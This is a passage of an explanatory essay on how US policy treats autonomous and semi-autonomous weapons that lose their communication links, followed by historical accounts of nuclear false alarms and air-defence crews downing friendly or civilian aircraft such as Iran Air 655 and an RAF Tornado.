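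A harder case arises if a bus full of civilians stops beside the launcher after the link is lost. The operator would call off the strike but can't. The directive doesn't require a semi-autonomous weapon to remain recallable, and a fire-and-forget missile usually isn't. The laws of war and the rules of engagement still bind the people who use the weapon, so in practice the operator has to judge, when selecting the target, how the scene might change while the drone is out of contact. Much more can change during ten minutes of flight than during ten seconds.

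### Weapons that may choose for themselves

An approved autonomous weapon may select and attack targets within its limits at all three moments, with or without a link. Scharre reads the 2023 limits on time and area to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in either. Once the link has failed, those limits and the weapon's target-recognition software are the only controls left.

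Senior officials review the weapon twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development they have to verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding they have to verify that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and a serious review would count jamming among those actions.

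Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, including defensive weapons that fire at objects, such as incoming missiles, under the supervision of operators who can intervene. In 2012 the exemption covered only the defence of crewed bases and platforms. Scharre explains that this kept people on hand to shut the weapon down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text extends the exemption to weapons away from the base they defend, and to weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre notes that the Pentagon could now put a supervised system such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval.

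The supervisor of an uncrewed armed vessel needs a link to it. If an enemy jams the link, nobody can stop the weapon from firing at a friendly aircraft that it has mistaken for a missile. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can stop it even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and it lists jamming and communications degradation among the causes of failure. These definitions suggest that the vessel needs either a second way for the operator to reach it or an automatic stop, but the directive never states this, and a programme office could read it differently. An automatic stop would leave the vessel defenceless during jamming, which is easier to accept when nobody is aboard than on a crewed destroyer.

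### The last stretch of an attack in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made these distinctions matter far more often. Both sides use large numbers of small attack drones that a pilot steers by live video. The link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone is low, hills or buildings block the signal, and any jammer protecting the target is close. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive argued in War on the Rocks that the war had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones.

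Both armies responded by fitting some drones with software that guides them over the last stretch of the flight. The pilot marks a target while the video still works, and the drone follows the target's image by itself. Some pilots instead use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact.

An example with invented numbers shows why the software is attractive. Suppose pilots bring 100 drones within sight of their targets, and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them before impact. Without the software, at most 40 hit. If the software completes three out of four of the interrupted attacks, 45 more hit, for a total of at most 85. The other 15 interrupted drones miss or hit something else. Nobody can call off any of the 60 interrupted attacks, whereas without the software most of those drones would have crashed.

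Hit rates reported from combat need careful reading because manufacturers have drones to sell and armies have an interest in looking effective. Either can raise the figure by leaving out drones that the enemy jammed before the pilot found a target. Software that guides a drone only over the last stretch to its target can't help in those cases.

Under the American definitions, this software makes a drone semi-autonomous. The directive lists "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets" as a permitted function, so such a drone would not need senior review. A drone that flies into a jammed area and looks for its own targets would be autonomous. Jamming creates pressure to build autonomous drones, because a drone that needs a person to choose its target cannot attack if a jammer cuts the link before the person chooses.

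### The dispute over the review

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when it issued the 2023 directive, presented it as a procedure. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted him describing its changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and explaining that it bans no particular weapon. Lawfare likewise says the directive only sets out when a weapon needs an extra review. Horowitz added that it does not cover early research, including field experiments with prototypes. A laboratory could therefore test a drone that chooses its own targets under jamming before any senior official had reviewed it.

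The rewrite also set up a working group to advise programme offices. Horowitz called it "essentially a clearing house" for people unsure whether their weapon needs review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Scharre thinks this fixed a problem, since the old directive required a review but didn't specify where to apply for one.

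Human Rights Watch objects that the directive imposes a procedure rather than a limit. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define what is appropriate or who decides. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The revised directive also removed several references to "control". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment.

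The new definition of "unintended engagement" covers unacceptable collateral damage as well as force aimed at the wrong target. This weakens one of Human Rights Watch's objections, its fear that the definition leaves out other harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch does not quote the words about collateral damage.

Its complaint about secrecy is much stronger. It cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons, and DefenseScoop got a similar answer that September. Outsiders can't tell whether officials have ever rejected a weapon or asked what one would do with its link cut, though Horowitz may well be right that the process works. The most likely reason for an urgent waiver request is a war in which the enemy is jamming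 American drones, which is also when a weapon's behaviour without a link matters most. A waiver would at least leave the legal review in place, because a separate paragraph of the directive requires it.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to the policy.

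Senator Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis, given that the memorandum also aimed to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter that June, Gallego asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including incidents resulting from the recommendations of AI decision aids, which the 2023 text leaves out.

Tan (2026) argues in the Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions need only an update, although people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS would go further and treat the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

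The lost-link case gives some support to CSIS. Suppose a decision aid finds a launcher and proposes a strike, an officer approves it in five seconds, and a drone flies into jamming. The drone counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. But no one contributed to the attack after those five seconds, and the definition does not require the officer to have looked at the evidence. Rules that cover only the drone leave out the part of the process most likely to go wrong. Tan's more modest approach has a practical advantage. Engineers and lawyers have worked with the present categories since 2012, and a definition that covered every program between a sensor and a weapon might send more systems to review than officials could examine properly.

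Congress may write some of these rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would codify the existing review. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, and have "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". The military would also have to record failures and near misses in a central repository.

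This wording fits a jammed drone badly, because jamming removes manual control. A strict reading would require the drone to stop when its link fails, and could rule out even the last-stretch software used in Ukraine. A loose reading would require only that manual control work whenever the link does. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, which makes the loose reading more likely. The 2012 clause was clearer, and Congress could extend it to supervised weapons by adding one sentence. The draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

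### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since November 2013, mainly at UN arms talks in Geneva. In November 2026, governments there decided to start drafting rules. That decision does not settle the old disagreement about whether the rules should be binding.

In 2023, Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries that wanted a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that a growing number of states are calling for regulation or a ban. The United States opposed negotiating new law and in 2021 proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support. It was the first country to publish a detailed policy of its own. Many others have since taken positions, but a position on a treaty does not specify how a drone should behave when it loses contact with its operator.

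Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", as well as all autonomous weapons that target people. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argued that "meaningful" is too vague for negotiators and that "mindful" would emphasize deliberate, conscious judgment. Either word would probably allow a drone to finish attacking a launcher that a person had chosen with care a few seconds earlier. Neither makes clear whether a person who sets a two-hour limit and a boundary on a map, and then loses contact, still controls what the weapon attacks. American policy allows approved weapons to attack under these conditions, and a treaty that left the point vague would let any government interpret it as allowing the same.

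### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. The command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, and each service would set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

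*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operations. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. A new unified command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces quickly.

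Directive 3000.09 would bind the new Autonomous Warfare Command as it binds the rest of the department, but it is less clear who would have to test what the command's drones do without a link. The directive makes the military services, the defence agencies and US Special Operations Command, which it names individually, responsible for designing and testing weapons. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" too. If it gets them, the next version of the directive will have to give it the matching duties, or the headquarters buying the most drones could have the least explicit obligation to test them under jamming.

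## How did nuclear warning systems raise false alarms, and how were they recognised?

False warnings of nuclear attack have come from a failed chip, a software test, a break in telephone lines, sunlight on clouds and a notice that failed to reach the right people. Officers usually recognised false warnings by checking them against sensors that the fault had not affected. In the best-documented case, on 3 June 1980, American officers decided within minutes that the missiles on their screens did not exist, but took 32 minutes to end the alarm.

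### The American warning chain in 1980

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated that alarm. They explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. Something that triggered a false detection in one kind of sensor would probably not trigger one in the other. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, but one from a submarine near the coast could take much less.

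The data went to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, which assessed it and sent the result to three other command posts. One was the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The others were the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays of any submarine attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. Radar tracks of land-based missiles reached SAC only through NORAD.

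When a warning appeared, the four posts talked by conference call. The lowest level, a missile display conference, was for duty officers. A threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could trigger steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

Display conferences were routine because the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979, and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980, there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats, or about twelve a day in total. Every routine conference followed a physical event or a change to the sensors. NORAD officials thought that equipment errors happened two or three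 times a year, but they had kept no records of them. Duty officers therefore had daily practice with ambiguous sensor readings, but almost none with equipment errors that produced false reports of missiles.

Only four alarms in 1979 and the first half of 1980 reached the threat assessment level. One began on 3 October 1979, when a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, got a call about it at four in the morning. Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

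### Thirty-two minutes on 3 June 1980

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the night's events from the senators' report and declassified Pentagon and NORAD documents. The times below are in Eastern Daylight Time and follow his *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

| Time | Displays and NORAD's assessments | What people did |
|---|---|---|
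| 02:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later | SAC reportedly calls NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
| 02:27 | | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD: "all clear" | |
| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared | Crews probably get the order to stop engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
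| 02:39 | Soon afterwards, probably at the Pentagon: 220 land-based missiles that have already landed | Pentagon duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD: false | |
| 02:49 | | Pentagon duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD: formal "no" | |
| 02:57 | | Conference closes |
| 02:58 | | SAC ends its own alert |

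According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers rejected the warning because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. All of this information was available early. NORAD had denied the attack up to three times before it issued the formal "no" that ended the matter.

The upgrade to a higher conference at 02:49 is the hardest step to explain. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, since deciding to stop did not require the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. According to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, someone requested NORAD's assessment at that point, although NORAD's own chronology records that it gave one nine minutes earlier.

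The sources also differ on SAC's first call to NORAD, which only the senators mention, and on when the Pacific aircraft took off. The senators put take-off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, whereas NORAD's chronology puts it three minutes before the formal "no". Either way, NORAD had assessed the warning as false before the aircraft took off. The aircraft stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The president's airborne command post taxied into position near Washington but did not take off.

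That collection takes its title from a call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Odom reported 2,200 incoming missiles, and Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called back to say it was a false alarm. The Archive's 2012 text dates this to 9 November 1979, but *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) and *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) date it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because the call woke Brzezinski, and the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m. (Forden, *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*). Kimball still blames the exercise software that caused the November alarm, so the two stories have evidently become mixed.

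### The chip, and the repeat on 6 June

NORAD sent the other command posts a constant stream of test messages to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that assembled the messages randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. A zero count could become 2, 200 or 2,020, and each command post could receive a different number.

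NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages. When another post asked about the missiles, NORAD's staff could check their own screens and correctly answer that there weren't any, but they couldn't see the message that had prompted the question.

The fault had already appeared on 28 May, when false warnings showed 2,020 missiles at SAC for six seconds and 9,000 at the alternate command centre. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation. After 3 June, its engineers restored the computers to that night's configuration to try to reproduce the error.

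The false alarm recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate command centre's showed 2,020. SAC again sent crews to start their engines. This time the Pentagon opened a display conference after two minutes, NORAD gave its formal "no" about 90 seconds later, and the call ended four minutes after the first false display. SAC waited another 13 minutes to end its own alert. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, noted that the alarm had stayed below the threat assessment level.

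The chip is the likely cause, but this has not been proven. As Podvig points out, stray twos do not explain a display of 6 or 9,000 missiles. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests. NORAD's fixes did not depend on whether the chip was at fault. It gave its staff a display of outgoing messages, added checks that each message matched the data behind it, and stopped using the attack format for line tests.

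### A convincing attack, 9 November 1979

Seven months earlier, the same command posts had received a false warning of a much more plausible attack. NORAD was running software that simulated a Soviet strike, and the output got into the live warning system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive, the cause was less clear, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

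Headlines to a later National Security Archive posting put the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes how, unlike the random digits of 1980, they formed the expected pattern of an attack on command centres, bombers and missile fields, and appeared at all four command posts. The false data had come from one computer system, so the four matching displays were weaker confirmation than they seemed. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several apparently independent sources wrong together.

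Officers recognised the 1979 false alarm by checking the raw data from the satellites and radars, which Forden reports showed no attack. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the simulated data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes from the data's first appearance to be confident that no attack was under way. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. That may be true, but they were also defending their command's record.

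By the time the alarm ended, at least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the command post without the president. Missile crews had received a preliminary warning. All these steps were reversible, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, still complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing and been told there was no money. After the alarms, the Pentagon built a separate test facility.

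### Silence from the Arctic, 1961

In late 1961, during the Berlin crisis, SAC reacted to an absence of data. The best account is Fryklund's (1962) report for the Washington Star, *4-Minute Nightmare*. At about 5 a.m., lights at SAC headquarters indicated trouble with the two radar stations that watched for missiles coming over the Arctic. Officers tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and found the lines dead.

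An enemy might well have begun an attack by destroying the radar stations. Equipment failure was the other possible explanation, but so many duplicate circuits linked the sites that losing them all at once was supposed to be impossible. Intelligence agencies had no reports of Soviet preparations, which counted against an attack. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered every bomber on alert to taxi to the runway. Communications returned after slightly more than four minutes, and it became clear that the stations had not been attacked. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, and 12½ minutes after Power's order half the bomber force was ready to take off. Power then returned the bombers to routine alert.

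The failure occurred at the one point where all the duplicate lines ran together. The Air Force's official history, Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, helps explain how the designers could have missed the danger. Ray reports that each radar station had two widely separated routes to Colorado Springs. The one in Greenland used both an undersea cable through Newfoundland and a radio route through Baffin Island. But SAC's display got its data from the computer in Colorado Springs, so a break between there and Nebraska could cut SAC off from both radar stations and from the headquarters it would have called to ask about them.

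Disaster-Wise (2014), a personal blog, dates the incident to 24 November and attributes it to a technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs. Its account fits Fryklund's story but is weak evidence, and officials in 1962 refused to publish the exact cause. They did publicise how quickly the bombers had got ready. They also stressed that bombers in the air would have turned back unless they received a further order, leaving at least two hours for checks.

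Like the burglar alarm with a cut cable, SAC had treated a line fault as a possible attack.

### Petrov and the five missiles, 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol conclude in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that the satellite had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile field in Montana. The satellite, the missile field and the sun were in line at that moment. They inferred the explanation from this geometry, but the Soviet Union apparently began watching the same fields from a different angle with another satellite the next year.

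Petrov had little independent evidence. According to a Chatham House case study, readings from other satellites matched the alarm, the computer gave it the highest reliability rating, and bad weather prevented a visual check. Ground radars had found nothing, but they could detect warheads only about 15 minutes before impact, whereas the satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes' warning. Empty radar screens would therefore have been consistent with a real attack for the first 15 minutes. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, and reported a false alarm.

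According to Chatham House, Petrov reported the alert to his superiors and told them he judged it false, and the computer may already have sent them the warning automatically. In the popular version, he saved the world by refusing to pass the alert on. Kimball and Forden also say that he refused.

Podvig doubts that the fate of the world depended on Petrov's decision. The headquarters of the warning system, the General Staff and the Soviet leader were all above Petrov in the hierarchy. Podvig told Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) that the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. If so, a mistake by Petrov could have led at most to a preliminary command, which prepares the chain of command for a launch order but launches nothing. Others describe Soviet doctrine as including the option of launching before the warheads arrived, as David Hoffman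 does in reporting that Senator Roberts (1998), in *NATO Expansion*, had reprinted in the Congressional Record. If Podvig is right, the night was less dangerous, but Petrov's judgement was no less sound, because he had to decide without knowing what his superiors would do.

### A research rocket, 25 January 1995

In the Norwegian case, Russian radar correctly detected a four-stage rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. The rocket was bigger than any of the 607 research rockets Norway had launched since 1962, and on radar it resembled an American submarine-launched missile. In December, Norway had sent Russia notice of the launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

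According to Hoffman, the crews feared being punished for a panicky false alarm but also feared missing a real attack, so they reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty passed the alert up for similar reasons, which activated the three briefcases through which Russian leaders can authorise a nuclear launch. President Boris Yeltsin spoke by telephone with the other two holders while they followed the rocket on their terminals.

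The rocket's path led away from Russia, and the satellites watching American missile fields would have shown no other launches. Both counted against an attack, but officers had reason not to dismiss the rocket at once, because a single warhead exploding high in the atmosphere could blind Russian radars before a larger attack.

Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig rates it 3 out of 10. He thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for him the next day. Yeltsin had a motive to publicise the briefcase, because the war in Chechnya was making the Russian army look weak. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, said that Russian forces received a signal to raise their readiness,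 while a former Russian diplomat wrote that the alert reportedly never reached the missile crews. On either account, any step the Russians took was reversible.

### Does a person in the loop prevent mistakes?

Podvig concludes from the false alarms of June 1980 that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Officers follow procedures, and people who expect an attack at any minute write procedures that favour acting. That expectation also affects what officers regard as sound judgement.

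SAC's instructions are the best evidence for this. They required the duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of a missile attack. On 3 June the officer had a second display, fed directly by the sensors, that showed no missiles, but the instructions did not require the officer to compare the two. On 6 June SAC sounded the alarm again, even though everyone knew by then that the system could produce false warnings. Podvig suggests that a checklist with an option for "I don't trust this thing" might have helped. Afterwards SAC changed only the procedure, telling the same officers, with the same screens, to compare the two displays first under most conditions.

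Hart and Goldwater drew the opposite lesson, concluding that officers had made up for the machines' failure by judging the data correctly and taking no irrevocable step. They considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines, because the aircraft would have only minutes to escape a real attack.

The senators are right about the outcome, but it was due in large part to the limits on the duty officer's authority. That officer could order crews to start engines but not to attack, and the same limits would have applied to a frightened or credulous officer. This supports Podvig's emphasis on procedure. However, no one asked a president to order a launch during any of the American alarms, so they cannot show how a president would have made that decision, which matters most.

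Good judgement also depends on having evidence to check a warning against. Petrov's rule that a real attack would involve more than five missiles would have failed in November 1979, when the screens showed 1,400 in a realistic pattern. In 1995 Russian officers had a reason to take even one missile seriously. In both American computer alarms, officers could compare the warning with separate sensor data. Podvig asks readers to imagine the random numbers of 1980 replaced by an assessment from a sophisticated AI program. Calling NORAD might not help if its staff did not know how the program had produced the assessment. The assessment might also be coherent, like the 1979 exercise data, and so lack the obvious errors that exposed the faulty chip in 1980. Experiments would be needed to find out whether officers would defer to such an assessment, but to check it they would at least need access to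 the separate satellite and radar readings.

A rule that officers should ignore inconsistent warnings would also be dangerous. Hart and Goldwater worried that an enemy might feed stray data into the system just before a real attack, so that officers would be busy looking for a fault. Minor precautions that crews can reverse are a reasonable response, but they carry a risk because the other side may see them. In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

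### The alarms that ended well

None of these alarms led to a nuclear war, but historians would probably have been unable to study one that did, so the record is subject to survivorship bias. We can learn from these cases how officers caught particular errors, but much less about how likely they were to miss one.

Secrecy also affects which cases are known. SAC kept the 1961 alarm quiet until it had fixed the fault, and then told a story that flattered its bomber crews. The public learned of the 28 May 1980 error only from declassified documents. No regular record exists of equipment errors before June 1980. Some of the missing incidents were surely trivial, but others may have been more embarrassing than the known ones.

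According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan adds that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened in fairly lucky circumstances. Officers might have taken their response further during a serious confrontation, or if Soviet missile tests had been under way at the time. The alarms of 1961 and 1983 did come at tense times and still ended well, which offers some reassurance, though two cases are not many.

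Wright notes that the Soviet Union tested 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. If the launches came at random times, the chance of a test during a given 32-minute alarm was only about 1 in 300. In a crisis the events would not be independent, because the tension that makes officers nervous can also bring more exercises, alerts and interference with communications.

A real launch had already caused one of the four threat assessment conferences. In mid-March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the call ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. If the chip had failed during those five minutes,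 officers who checked the sensors would have found real Soviet missiles in the air.

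## Why have air-defence crews shot down friendly and civilian aircraft?

Air-defence crews have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft because they misidentified them and could not reach anyone in time to correct the mistake. The three crews described here had between 43 seconds and 3 minutes 40 seconds, whereas American officers who doubted a warning of Soviet land-based missiles had up to 30 minutes to check it.

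All three cases involve identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship or ground station sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. The reply can come in several modes. Airliners use Mode III, but military aircraft can too, so a Mode III reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is harmless. A correct reply in the encrypted Mode 4 is good evidence of a friend. Getting no reply proves little, because an enemy and a friend with a broken transponder both fail to answer.

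### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Iranian fighters also used the airfield, and the flight's route took it towards the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff, two of the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The official American inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which had recorded the flight second by second.

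| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What members of the crew recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 feet, the highest it reached |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 feet |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 feet (one operator); 7,700 feet (another) |
| 12 | 12,370 | Hearing that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 feet |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 | 7,000 feet |

The airliner never descended before the missile hit it. Some of the low altitudes people remembered may come from after the hit, when it passed through 7,800 feet while falling into the sea. But at least one operator was reporting a descent over the ship's internal voice circuit in the 20 to 30 seconds before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire.

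By then the crew had believed for several minutes that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. Aegis had queried the transponder and received only the airliner's correct Mode III code. But the identification supervisor was also using a separate indicator that picked up replies from a set distance. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The distance setting did not update as the selection followed the airliner, so the indicator was still picking up replies from the airport. It displayed a military code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thinks the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because radio signals were travelling unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions.

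The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator added that label to the ship's large screens. Those screens showed each aircraft's position and course but could not show its altitude, which appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles. The senior officers therefore saw the wrong label but not the altitude that would have cast doubt on the report that the aircraft was diving.

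The operator who reported the descent had a readout that showed a steady climb. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of an attack misperceives evidence that doesn't fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the operator may have read out the falling distance to the aircraft and listeners may have mistaken it for altitude. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed on the reports without checking the readout on his own console, while Rogers was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

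Nobody outside the ship could establish whether the aircraft was an F-14 or an airliner. Vincennes broadcast repeated warnings, but the airliner's pilot was probably talking to air traffic controllers and not listening to the distress frequency. American ships had too few civil-band radios to monitor that frequency and speak to controllers at the same time. No fighters were on patrol to identify the aircraft by sight. When Vincennes told the task force commander that it intended to shoot down an F-14, the commander agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. But the commander had no usable real-time data link and was relying on what Vincennes had said, so the approval added no evidence that the aircraft was an F-14.

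One officer aboard Vincennes jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers, the ship's captain, raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the aircraft harmless, but it was not flying towards his ship, which weakens his judgement as evidence against Rogers.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that the false report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since an attacker could also use a civil code, fly along an airway and stay high until late. Crowe had earlier wrongly announced that the aircraft was diving at between 7,000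 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Crowe is right that a climb would not have proved the aircraft innocent, but Rogers might still have held fire if the large screen had shown the aircraft climbing. He had already declined to fire at 20 miles, against the air-defence officer's advice, because the ship had detected no fighter radar.

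### The Patriot battery and the British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, covers only the Tornado.

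In the Tornado case the software itself produced the wrong label, whereas on Vincennes people had attached the wrong label to good data. The Patriot computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions, were based on the many such missiles available worldwide and were very broad. The Tornado met all of them as it began its descent, and the crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at their radar. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

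IFF failed on both sides, although the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working. It queried the Tornado but got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the cockpit might not have shown it. Ground crew had checked the equipment before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification.

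The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, and the inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. But if the power supply had failed, the Tornado might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The battery could reach its headquarters only indirectly. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked by radio to a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to battalion headquarters. They could in principle have asked for help through that battery, but they had about one minute and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The inquiry thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also suspected that the poor connection helped explain the missing Mode 1 codes, which would mean that bad communications had weakened the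 crew's ability to identify aircraft before the Tornado appeared.

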